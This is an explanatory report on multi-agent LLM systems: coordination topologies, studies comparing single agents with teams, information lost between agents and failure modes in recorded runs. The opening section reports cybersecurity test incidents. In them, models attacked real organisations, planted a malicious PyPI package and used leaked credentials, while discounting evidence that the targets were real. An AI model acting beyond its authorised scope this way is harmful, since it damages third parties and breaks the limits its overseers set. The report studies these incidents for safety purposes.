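In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one of the most important constraints was only in the prompt. The tests asked Claude models to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

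Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code in a package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It found an email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked, registered an account and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target.

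In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for simulated ones. It revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concluding that the false information was only part of the explanation, because the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real.

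The evidence was clearest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool results from the incident one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. For example, it treated the security scanners that installed the package as part of the simulation.

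Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real network made the model more likely to write that the network might be real, but had no clear effect on what it did. It abandoned the original upload only when a tool result contained an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Anthropic is more cautious about what the model believed, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that influences its actions.

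A correct instruction also quickly became less effective. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task was the last thing in the prompt, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80%. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

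## Coordination between agents

When several agents share a job, each must use its tools correctly, and their actions must fit together. Suppose the company divides its 400 customers among four agents. Coordinating them means directing the work, for instance by moving 30 customers from a slow agent to a fast one, or by giving each agent its own range of invoice numbers. If the agents exchange nothing, they are only running in parallel. If each one posts a note after every invoice, they are communicating, but the notes make no difference unless somebody acts on them.

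Coordination and communication are easy to tell apart in a team with a leader. In Kim and colleagues' account, the leader coordinates by splitting up the task and monitoring progress, and the other agents communicate by reporting their findings to it. In a group of equals, one message often does both, because reporting a finding can also change what the other agents do next.

### Five arrangements

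Kim and colleagues compare five topologies. Suppose the company wants to find out why its sales have fallen.

- A single agent looks into prices, complaints and competitors in turn and keeps everything in one history.
- Independent agents each investigate alone, and a final step joins their reports. In Kim and colleagues' version, this step puts the reports one after another without comparing them or taking a vote.
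- A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that gives each of the others a question, reads the answers, and either combines them or starts another round. The others, called subagents, communicate only with the orchestrator.
- A decentralized team has no leader. Every agent shares its findings with every other over several rounds of debate, and the group settles on an explanation.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its subagents can also exchange some messages directly.

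In the table, k is the number of passes each agent makes through the agent loop in a round, n is the number of agents, r is the number of orchestration rounds, and d is the number of debate rounds. The last two columns are averages over all of Kim and colleagues' tests, most of which used three agents, not counting any orchestrator.

| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | Model calls grow with | Turns per task | Success rate |
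|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Nobody | k | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Each agent to the final step | n × k | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Centralized | Orchestrator with each subagent | r × n × k | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | d × n × k | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator with each subagent, and some subagents with each other | r × n × k, plus direct exchanges | 44.3 | 45.2% |

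Four of the five success rates are within 2.5 percentage points of each other, yet the hybrid team took six times as many turns as the single agent. Of the teams, the independent agents took the fewest turns and had the lowest success rate, because nothing in the system caught mistakes or reconciled conflicting answers.

The number of communication lines also grows faster when all agents talk to each other than when they go through an orchestrator. An orchestrator with n subagents needs n lines, while a fully connected group of n agents needs n(n − 1)/2. Both need three lines when n is 3, but when n is 10 the orchestrator needs 10 and the fully connected group needs 45. However, all information in a centralized team has to pass through the orchestrator, and the job stops if the orchestrator fails.

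Agents can coordinate through a shared database or document. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this when agents need to build on each other's findings as they go. If one agent stops, the others can carry on. However, two agents may follow the same lead without noticing. They may also respond to each other's entries indefinitely, so the system needs a rule for when to stop, such as a time limit or several rounds without a new finding. For most purposes, Anthropic suggests starting with an orchestrator and subagents.

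### Two posts from June 2025

Developers disagree about whether teams of agents are worth using, and two posts published a day apart in June 2025 set out the main positions. On 12 June, Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that such teams were fragile and that developers should rule them out by default. Yan was writing on behalf of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin.

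Yan's example is a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first subagent misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't move like the one in Flappy Bird. A final agent then has to combine the mismatched parts.

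Giving both subagents the original request would prevent the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles because neither subagent can see the other's decisions. Yan therefore recommends that agents share their full histories, not just selected messages. Yan also reminds developers that every action involves unstated decisions, which can conflict when agents make them separately.

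The simplest system that follows both principles is a single agent. For jobs too long for one context window, Yan proposes using a separate model to condense the history. Yan thought that having agents talk out their differences, as two engineers would, was not yet a solution, because agents in 2025 were not much more reliable at this than a single agent was at the whole job.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent plans how to research a question, creates subagents that search different aspects of it at the same time, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better on an internal test than Opus 4 alone. Asked to name all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system divided the companies among subagents and found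 the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

Anthropic attributes most of the advantage to computation. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance by itself. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team typically uses almost four times as many as a single agent. The 90.2% advantage therefore shows that dividing up a search is an effective way to use more computation, including on material that wouldn't fit in one context window, but not that a team makes better use of the same amount.

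The two posts conflict less than their titles suggest. Anthropic accepted that teams were a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, and gave most programming as an example. Yan did not object to how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used a subagent at the time, which was to answer a well-defined question without writing any code. Searches rarely interfere with each other, whereas two agents writing one program constantly make choices that affect each other. The posts disagreed about how to handle the many tasks in between, and neither had evidence on that. Yan argued from examples and experience, and Anthropic from one internal test of one kind of work.

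Even in research, much depended on how the lead agent assigned the work. Early versions of Anthropic's research system created as many as 50 subagents for simple queries. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic fixed this by giving every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The prompts also specified how much effort to use, from one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research.

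### How both positions have changed

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) advises developers to start with a single agent. Multi-agent systems used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks, and some developers spent months building elaborate ones before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well. Anthropic recommends several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material from one subtask would clutter the context of another, when subtasks can run in parallel, and when different subtasks need different tools or instructions. It expects running agents in parallel to make the work more thorough rather than faster, because the extra computation often makes the whole job take longer.

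The same guide advises against dividing work by role. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows the reasons for its choices. It is better to split a task into parts that can be done with little information about each other, such as research on the Asian market and research on the European one. This is close to Yan's argument about context, though Anthropic uses it to decide where to split a task and Yan used it to argue against splitting.

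Cognition has moved toward using multiple agents. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) announced a coordinator that gives parts of a large task to other copies of Devin, each in its own virtual machine, then resolves conflicts and combines the results. A month later, Yan's *Multi-Agents* (2026) reported that some teams of agents now work, provided that only one agent makes changes while the others advise and check.

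One kind of multi-agent team is a coding agent with a reviewer. When the coding agent is Devin, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe. Yan found that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, an exception to the 2025 advice that agents should share all their context. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code alone, so it may question an instruction that the coding agent followed. It also has a short history, while the coding agent may have been working for hours. After the review, the coding agent uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which objections matter.

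In 2025, Yan expected agents to become good at passing context to each other as a side effect of learning to communicate better with people. The 2026 post describes a harder process, in which each communication problem took separate work to fix. Managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and assumed that the agents under them could see the same information. Those agents didn't pass on discoveries that other agents needed. Yan attributes these problems to a lack of training on tasks that require sharing context.

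The two companies now give similar advice for ordinary work: use one agent where possible, and otherwise use a manager and clearly separated subtasks. They differ more on large groups of agents without a manager. Yan calls these "mostly a distraction" and points out that the best-known demonstrations, such as a C compiler written by many agents, had a simple test of success that most software lacks. Cognition has since launched Security Swarm, which Forkast describes as finding and validating security flaws, a task with a clearer test of success than most.

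### Kim and colleagues' experiment

Neither company has published a controlled comparison of the five arrangements, but Kim, Gu and colleagues did in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. Every arrangement used the same prompts and tools.

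The table shows the best and worst team on each benchmark. The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% on the finance tasks means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
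| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, but almost none of the individual results were close to that average. Large gains in finance cancelled out large losses in crafting. On the other five benchmarks, no team beat the single agent by 10% or more.

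Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to explain the two extremes. In one task, the agent has to craft a diorite wall, a block in the game. A single agent looks up the recipe, places six pieces of diorite on the crafting grid in two rows of three, and crafts the wall. The centralized team splits the work among three agents. One researches the recipe, although looking it up takes a single call. Another checks the inventory, although every agent can already see it. The third does the only necessary job, crafting the wall. Messages between the agents use up much of the budget.

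In the finance tasks, the single agent searches the web for news of a merger and gets superficial results, then searches company filings only shallowly, and spends its remaining turns moving from one source to the next. In the centralized team, one agent covers news and regulation, another covers the filings, and a third covers the effects on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. Each subtask takes substantial work and depends little on the others.

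Those records explain the centralized team's 50.3% loss in crafting better than they explain the independent agents' 70% loss. Independent agents don't send each other messages, so messages can't have used up their budget. Their loss more likely came from each agent having fewer passes to finish a task that can't be divided, and from the final step combining their results without checking them.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between finance and crafting to whether the steps depend on each other. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain it, since they scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and the two got nearly the same score, 0.41 and 0.42. The scores are weak evidence for their conclusion, because one of the three components is how much teams' performance had been observed to drop on the benchmark. The records themselves are better evidence, and the conclusion fits the general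 conditions for splitting a task well.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 260 results, to predict from a task's properties whether a team would help. Its best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. In the model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, expressed as the number of standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. A plausible reason is that a strong agent leaves few failures for a team to fix, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

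Kim and colleagues validated the threshold on 16 combinations, pairing each of eight models with SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of them, or 94%. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so its success rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The researchers also used both benchmarks to fit the final model, so the validation was not fully independent.

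The exact figure of 45% is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number in the formula runs from −0.074 to 0.155. If the second number stays fixed, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

It is also doubtful that the threshold is the study's most robust finding. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark are not independent evidence. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the term that produces the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. The term that easily passed the test shows only that systems of every kind score higher on tasks a single agent does well on. A related term also passed, with a p-value of 0.030, and indicates that arrangements with more coordination errors are at a greater disadvantage where the single agent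 is strong. The general idea behind the threshold therefore has some support.

The threshold is more reliable above 45%, where a team is unlikely to help much, than below it, where a team may or may not help. The decentralized team did gain slightly on WorkBench, where the single agent averaged 62.9%. The single agent averaged about 34% on both the finance tasks and Terminal-Bench, but the centralized team gained 80.8% on the finance tasks and lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

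### The 17-fold error figure

In a blog post about an earlier version of the study with 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. They described this as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The first figure could easily be misread as meaning that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

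Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times as often as the single agent, which failed on 53.4%. Kim and colleagues put the increase in task failures at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times. The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, because 17.2 times 53.4% is more than 100%. It is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work came from coordination failures. It may still be useful for comparing teams, but it had no significant effect on performance by itself in the statistical model once the other measures of coordination were included.

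### How far the results carry

The statistical model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler model, which uses only the language model's capability, the number of tools in the task and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. Adding detailed measurements of overhead, messages and errors therefore improved the predictions very little.

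Kim and colleagues report that the predictive model correctly identifies the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it. It did worse on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, three newer language models tested on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three, it predicted that a hybrid team would do best, scoring 56%. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and either a centralized or a decentralized team did best each time. The same test supports the idea that weaker agents gain more from working in a team. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%.

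The nine models in the main experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models will put more of today's tasks above the threshold, which favours single agents on those tasks. But people also give better models harder tasks, and newer models may be better at coordination itself, so measurements from older models can't show which effect is stronger.

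The study also included mixed teams. In three pairings of a strong and a weak model from the same company, the centralized team scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher when the weak model was the orchestrator and the strong ones were the subagents. Anthropic's 2025 research system used the opposite arrangement. A difference of a few points on 100 web-browsing tasks is not enough evidence to reject that design, but it is a reason to test both.

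### Comparisons with equal budgets

Kim and colleagues describe their budgets as matched, but some of their own figures don't fit this description. Their settings allow a single agent at most ten passes through the loop, while the three subagents in a centralized team each get three passes per round for up to five rounds, or up to 45 in total. They also report that the hybrid team had almost the same success rate as the single agent but only a fifth as many successes per token, so it must have used far more tokens.

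If the teams in the crafting game had more computation and still did worse, the case against them is stronger, but the gain in finance may come partly from the extra computation. *PACE* (2026) states the general rule that a study meant to show that a team fails should give the single agent no more computation than the team, while a study that credits a team's success to coordination should give the single agent at least as much.

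*PACE* also objects to thresholds of this kind because relative gains shrink automatically as the starting score rises. If a team always doubles the odds of success, it raises a 30% success rate to 46%, a relative gain of 54%, but it raises an 80% rate to 89%, a relative gain of only 11%. The team looks less useful in the second case, even though it is equally useful in both by one reasonable measure, the change in odds. *PACE* therefore recommends comparing odds.

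Some later studies control the budget more directly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. Across models from three families, the single agent matched or beat the teams, except when the researchers made it hard enough for the single agent to use its context. This exception supports the view that teams help mainly by keeping each agent's context manageable. The study didn't test long tasks with tools, so its result doesn't contradict the benefits of dividing up a large search.

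*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the 45% threshold in customer service, where agents talk to a simulated user and follow a written policy. A single agent did better than a team at every level of capability and cost much less. A customer reveals the relevant facts one message at a time, so an orchestrator can't divide up the task in advance. The test was somewhat unfair to the team, however, because the orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions. When it ordered a change to the data, the database agent carried out the order as given only 25% of the time. Only two of the measured combinations were clearly below the threshold, too few to show whether teams help weak agents in this kind of work.

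Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that in programming, too, two models working together did worse than one alone. More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups of agents were told to maximise their joint revenue and could help each other without losing anything. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that had failed through lack of skill, and small rewards for sharing helped models that had the skill but didn't cooperate.

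### Adding more agents

Most of these teams had only a few members. Kim and colleagues found that the total number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one. With a fixed budget, each agent would soon have little left for its own work. They estimate that this becomes a serious problem beyond three or four agents, though in a separate test with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven.

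*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that performance first rises and then falls as agents join, in teams of up to eight. To test whether the decline came from the longer text each agent has to read in a larger team, the researchers padded the agents' contexts with extra tokens. They concluded that it came from the overhead of coordination and not just from the longer text. Their teams used one model and a very simple design, without voting or any way to change the workflow during a task.

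*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why accuracy levels off as agents are added. In its model, agents form a hierarchy that combines their answers layer by layer. As with correlated votes, adding agents helps less and less as accuracy nears a fixed limit. Raising that limit requires a change other than adding agents, such as choosing agents whose mistakes overlap less.

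A different design can postpone the decline. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents have no assigned jobs. They publish findings to a shared datastore, and the system limits how much each agent reads. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, performance kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the decline in other systems to unlimited reading. Because no agent waits for another, one agent's failure has little effect on the group. Seven working agents and one that failed at every step scored 19.4%, the same as the seven alone. That score also shows that the tasks were far beyond the agents' individual ability, where, under the 45% rule, a team has the most room to help.

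### Anthropic's two swarms

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported tests of larger groups of agents with current models. One task was to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a forum to coordinate on. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents in its usual way, assigning each to a particular section of code.

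With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000, but the two groups hadn't searched the same code. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were limited to. If only flaws in those directories are counted, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

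Most of the swarm's advantage therefore seems to come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. The experiment doesn't show whether independent agents with the same freedom would have done as well. Coordination may also have helped, since the agents built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such groups will eventually outperform uncoordinated search. For now the methods complement each other, since the swarm missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

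If an agent misses a flaw in this task, the other agents' work doesn't suffer. To test a job in which agents depend more on each other's work, Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. The agents again had a forum and their own machines, and they shared a code repository. To change the shared program, an agent had to submit a pull request, a proposed set of changes that somebody merges into the main version or rejects.

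Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. Agents running the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most unmerged, often because of conflicts. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents were the only ones that both shared a good deal of code and merged most of their changes.

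Keeping agents to separate files is a sensible way to avoid the conflicts Yan described, and it matches Anthropic's advice to split work where the parts are largely independent. It works only if the program can be divided that way. Sonnet 5's result is the best sign so far that agents can learn to work on parts that depend on each other, though it comes from one model and one project.

Telling the agents how to organise themselves had little effect. One version of the prompt let them form their own teams, another listed the teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers, and a third made one agent chief executive. The games were bad in all three versions, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games, which better coordination wouldn't fix. A high share of merged changes shows that the agents'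 code fits together, but it doesn't show that the game is good.

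## Information lost between agents

When one agent hands work to another, the receiver usually gets a report without the material behind it. A subagent looking into a company's falling sales might read 300 customer complaints and send the orchestrator one paragraph. This is done deliberately to keep the orchestrator's context small. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes search itself as compression, with subagents condensing what they find for the orchestrator.

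A subagent has to decide what to leave out of its report before it has seen what the others found. Suppose one reports that most complaints are about late deliveries, and another finds that the company changed couriers on 3 March. The orchestrator then has to work out whether the complaints began before or after that date. Every complaint was dated, but the first subagent had no reason to include the dates, so the orchestrator can't tell from its report, even though the report is accurate.

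A contract that lists the required fields prevents this kind of loss when the designer knows what the next step needs, such as the address on an invoice. In an investigation, nobody knows what the next step needs until the findings come in.

### Twelve appointments

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) work out mathematically what a short report should contain. In their main example, a service centre has twelve appointments and regular capacity for eleven. An outside provider could take the twelfth, but details of suitable providers are in separate records, one for each appointment. A specialist agent reads each record and sends a short report to a coordinator, which must either produce a complete plan that names the outside provider or correctly conclude that no such plan exists.

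If each specialist can only answer yes or no, it could answer either of two questions:

- Is this particular provider free? A yes completes the plan immediately. A no leaves open whether some other provider is free.
- Is any provider free? A yes shows the coordinator which record to open, but it still has to open the record to get the name. A no rules out that appointment.

The answers are equally short and equally accurate, but they leave the coordinator with different amounts of work. Suppose each appointment has a 60% chance of having one free provider, who is equally likely to be any of six. Ao and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

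| Question the specialists answer | Plan complete without opening a record | Average records opened | Most records opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: is this provider free? | 72% | 0.51 | 12 |
| All: is any provider free? | Almost never | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ten: is this provider free? Two: is any provider free? | 65% | 0.39 | 10 |

The mixture needs the fewest records on average, even though all twelve specialists have the same kind of information. Suppose all of them first answer about a particular provider, and then switch one at a time. A switch matters only if no other specialist has named a free provider. It adds one reading if the named provider would have been free, which has a 10% chance. It avoids one wasted reading if that specialist's record and the records of all those already switched are empty, which has a 40% chance for the first specialist, 16% for the second and 6.4% for the third.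 Switching helps only while this chance is above 10%, so the best number to switch is two, however many appointments there are.

Two reports can also be more useful together if they cover different things. Suppose two providers must attend the same appointment, and each is free in exactly one of 100 slots, with ten hourly slots on each of ten days. If both specialists report the day and the days match, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks to find out whether the providers share one. If one specialist reports the day and the other the hour, only one slot fits both reports, and two checks are enough. Each specialist communicates the same amount in both cases. However, the advantage applies to the worst case. When a common slot is unlikely, two reports of the day will usually differ, which immediately rules one out.

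Ao and colleagues also prove that reports chosen to finish as many jobs as possible immediately can greatly increase the work needed for the rest. For example, suppose any one of 100 appointments would complete a plan if it had an outside provider. Each has a 10% chance of having one, whose name is equally likely to be any of 100. Asking about particular names gives the best chance of an immediate plan, but the coordinator then opens about nine records on average and sometimes all 100. Asking whether any provider is free means it never has to open more than one. A test that rewards agents for answering without another tool call would therefore favour asking about names, which is the worse design.

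### What a reviewer can repair

Ao and colleagues divide the coordinator's risk of failure into two parts. Let H be everything the coordinator has at a given point, including the request, the reports and any records it has opened. Then

risk of failure = V(H) + e(H)

V(H) = E[1 − maxₐ P(a is correct | H)]

V(H) is the lowest risk that the available information allows. It is how often a coordinator would fail if it always chose the answer a most likely to be correct. The excess, e(H), is the additional risk from using that information badly.

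Suppose the coordinator has to answer without opening any records, and all twelve specialists have answered about a particular provider. In 28.2% of cases, none of those providers is free. The coordinator's best option is then to guess another provider for one of the appointments, which is right one time in nine, so V(H) is 25.1%. A coordinator that instead reports that no plan exists will be wrong in almost all of the 28.2%, so its excess risk is about 3.1 percentage points.

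A reviewer that sees the same twelve answers can remove at most those 3.1 points. It may notice that the coordinator gave up too early or that a plan puts twelve appointments into eleven places, but it can't work out a name that nobody passed on. Opening the records can reduce V(H) itself, here to zero. In the invoicing job, a reviewer that sees only the finished invoices can correct a wrong total, but it can't tell that the database left out 300 customers.

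A coordinator that returns to the source can stop reading once nothing in the unread material could make its answer wrong. If it needs to name one free provider, for example, it can stop at the first one it finds, whatever the other eleven records contain. The coordinator can also return to the source by asking a follow-up question of a specialist that still has its record, which is a reason to keep subagents available after they report.

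The theory assumes that reports and answers are accurate and that the records don't change while the coordinator is planning. If a provider accepts another booking after the specialist reads the record, a plan that looked certain can fail. The appointment calculations also assume that the probabilities are known and that one record reveals nothing about another. These assumptions suit a booking database better than an open-ended investigation, but the distinction between missing information and poor use of available information doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

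Ao and colleagues tested their designs with language agents that read service records written in ordinary language. On 24 sets of four to eight similar appointments, the coordinator always reached a correct decision. It opened an average of 1.46 records when every specialist answered about a particular provider, 1.58 when every specialist answered about any provider, and 1.00 with the best mixture. On 12 harder sets, appointments varied in length and some records took more effort to read than others. There, the mixture that should have required the least effort on average required slightly more than a simpler design, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

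A separate experiment tested review on eight cases. A planner working only from the reports made the right decision in five. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could request the full records got all eight right, after opening an average of 2.25 more records.

Ao and colleagues calculated the lowest possible risk for each set of reports, which averaged 45%, and found that every decision made from the reports alone had already reached it. The first kind of review therefore had no excess risk to remove, which supports the conclusion that it doesn't help, even though eight cases would normally be too few to show this. However, the agents were working on small, clearly defined problems. On messier work they would probably use their information less well, leaving a reviewer more to correct.

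### Failures in recorded runs

Researchers have read through records of agent teams at work to find out what goes wrong. The best-known such study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), examined seven open-source frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate a software company with agents in roles such as designer and tester. Its collection eventually grew to 1,642 recorded runs. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

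Cemri and colleagues began with more than 150 runs and no fixed categories, and noted every kind of failure they saw. At first, three people who labelled the same runs separately barely agreed, with a score of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they had revised the definitions, the score was 0.88. The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups. In the April 2025 version, which covered just over 200 runs, the shares were:

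| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | Repeating finished steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Withholding information, not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

In one case of withheld information, an agent operating a phone app didn't tell its supervising agent that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask, and it gave up after several failed logins. In a case of failed verification, ChatDev wrote a chess program, and its reviewing agents checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess.

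Withheld information made up less than 2% of the failures. This probably understates how much information is lost, because an annotator can recognise a loss only if the record shows that one agent had a fact another needed. An annotator could easily overlook the missing complaint dates in the sales investigation, for example.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev. Clearer instructions for each role raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a change in how the agents worked together raised it to 40.6%. They concluded that simple fixes were not enough. They also conjectured that better models wouldn't remove the problems, since an organisation of capable people can still fail if it is badly structured.

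Later studies suggest that verification is still a weak point. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 modes to agents carrying out investigations. Approving a wrong result distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this gap is expected, since a team that approves a wrong final answer has failed by definition. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated a probability for a prediction market. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

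*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the newer studies, covers more than 2,500 runs of agents based on models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, had its own documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only through messages. Some agents shared goals, while others, such as buyers and sellers, had opposing ones.

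No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some repeated another's calculations. In Ao and colleagues' terms, the agents sometimes reduced the excess risk but never the risk from missing or false information. In one case, an agent reported that it couldn't access the web because its browser tool was disabled, although it could have fetched pages with a command-line script. When the other agents accepted such a claim, no agent tried again.

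Agents also often failed to ask for what they needed. Whether they contacted another agent depended mostly on whether the task named the documents that agent held, and a directory of the available agents was not enough. One agent preparing an antitrust case listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet as "not reviewed because not provided", even though other agents it had never contacted held both. A reader of the finished document could not tell this from a real gap in the evidence. It would help if agents had to distinguish between a document that doesn't exist, one they asked for and didn't receive, and one they never looked for.

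Agents may fail to check more from habit than from inability. The reviewers in Ao and colleagues' study opened the records when their task offered that option, and the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study asked for documents when the task pointed to them. It is therefore safer to build the check into the workflow than to rely on agents to check unprompted, as Cognition does with a reviewing agent that works from the code alone.

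### One set of facts, two agents

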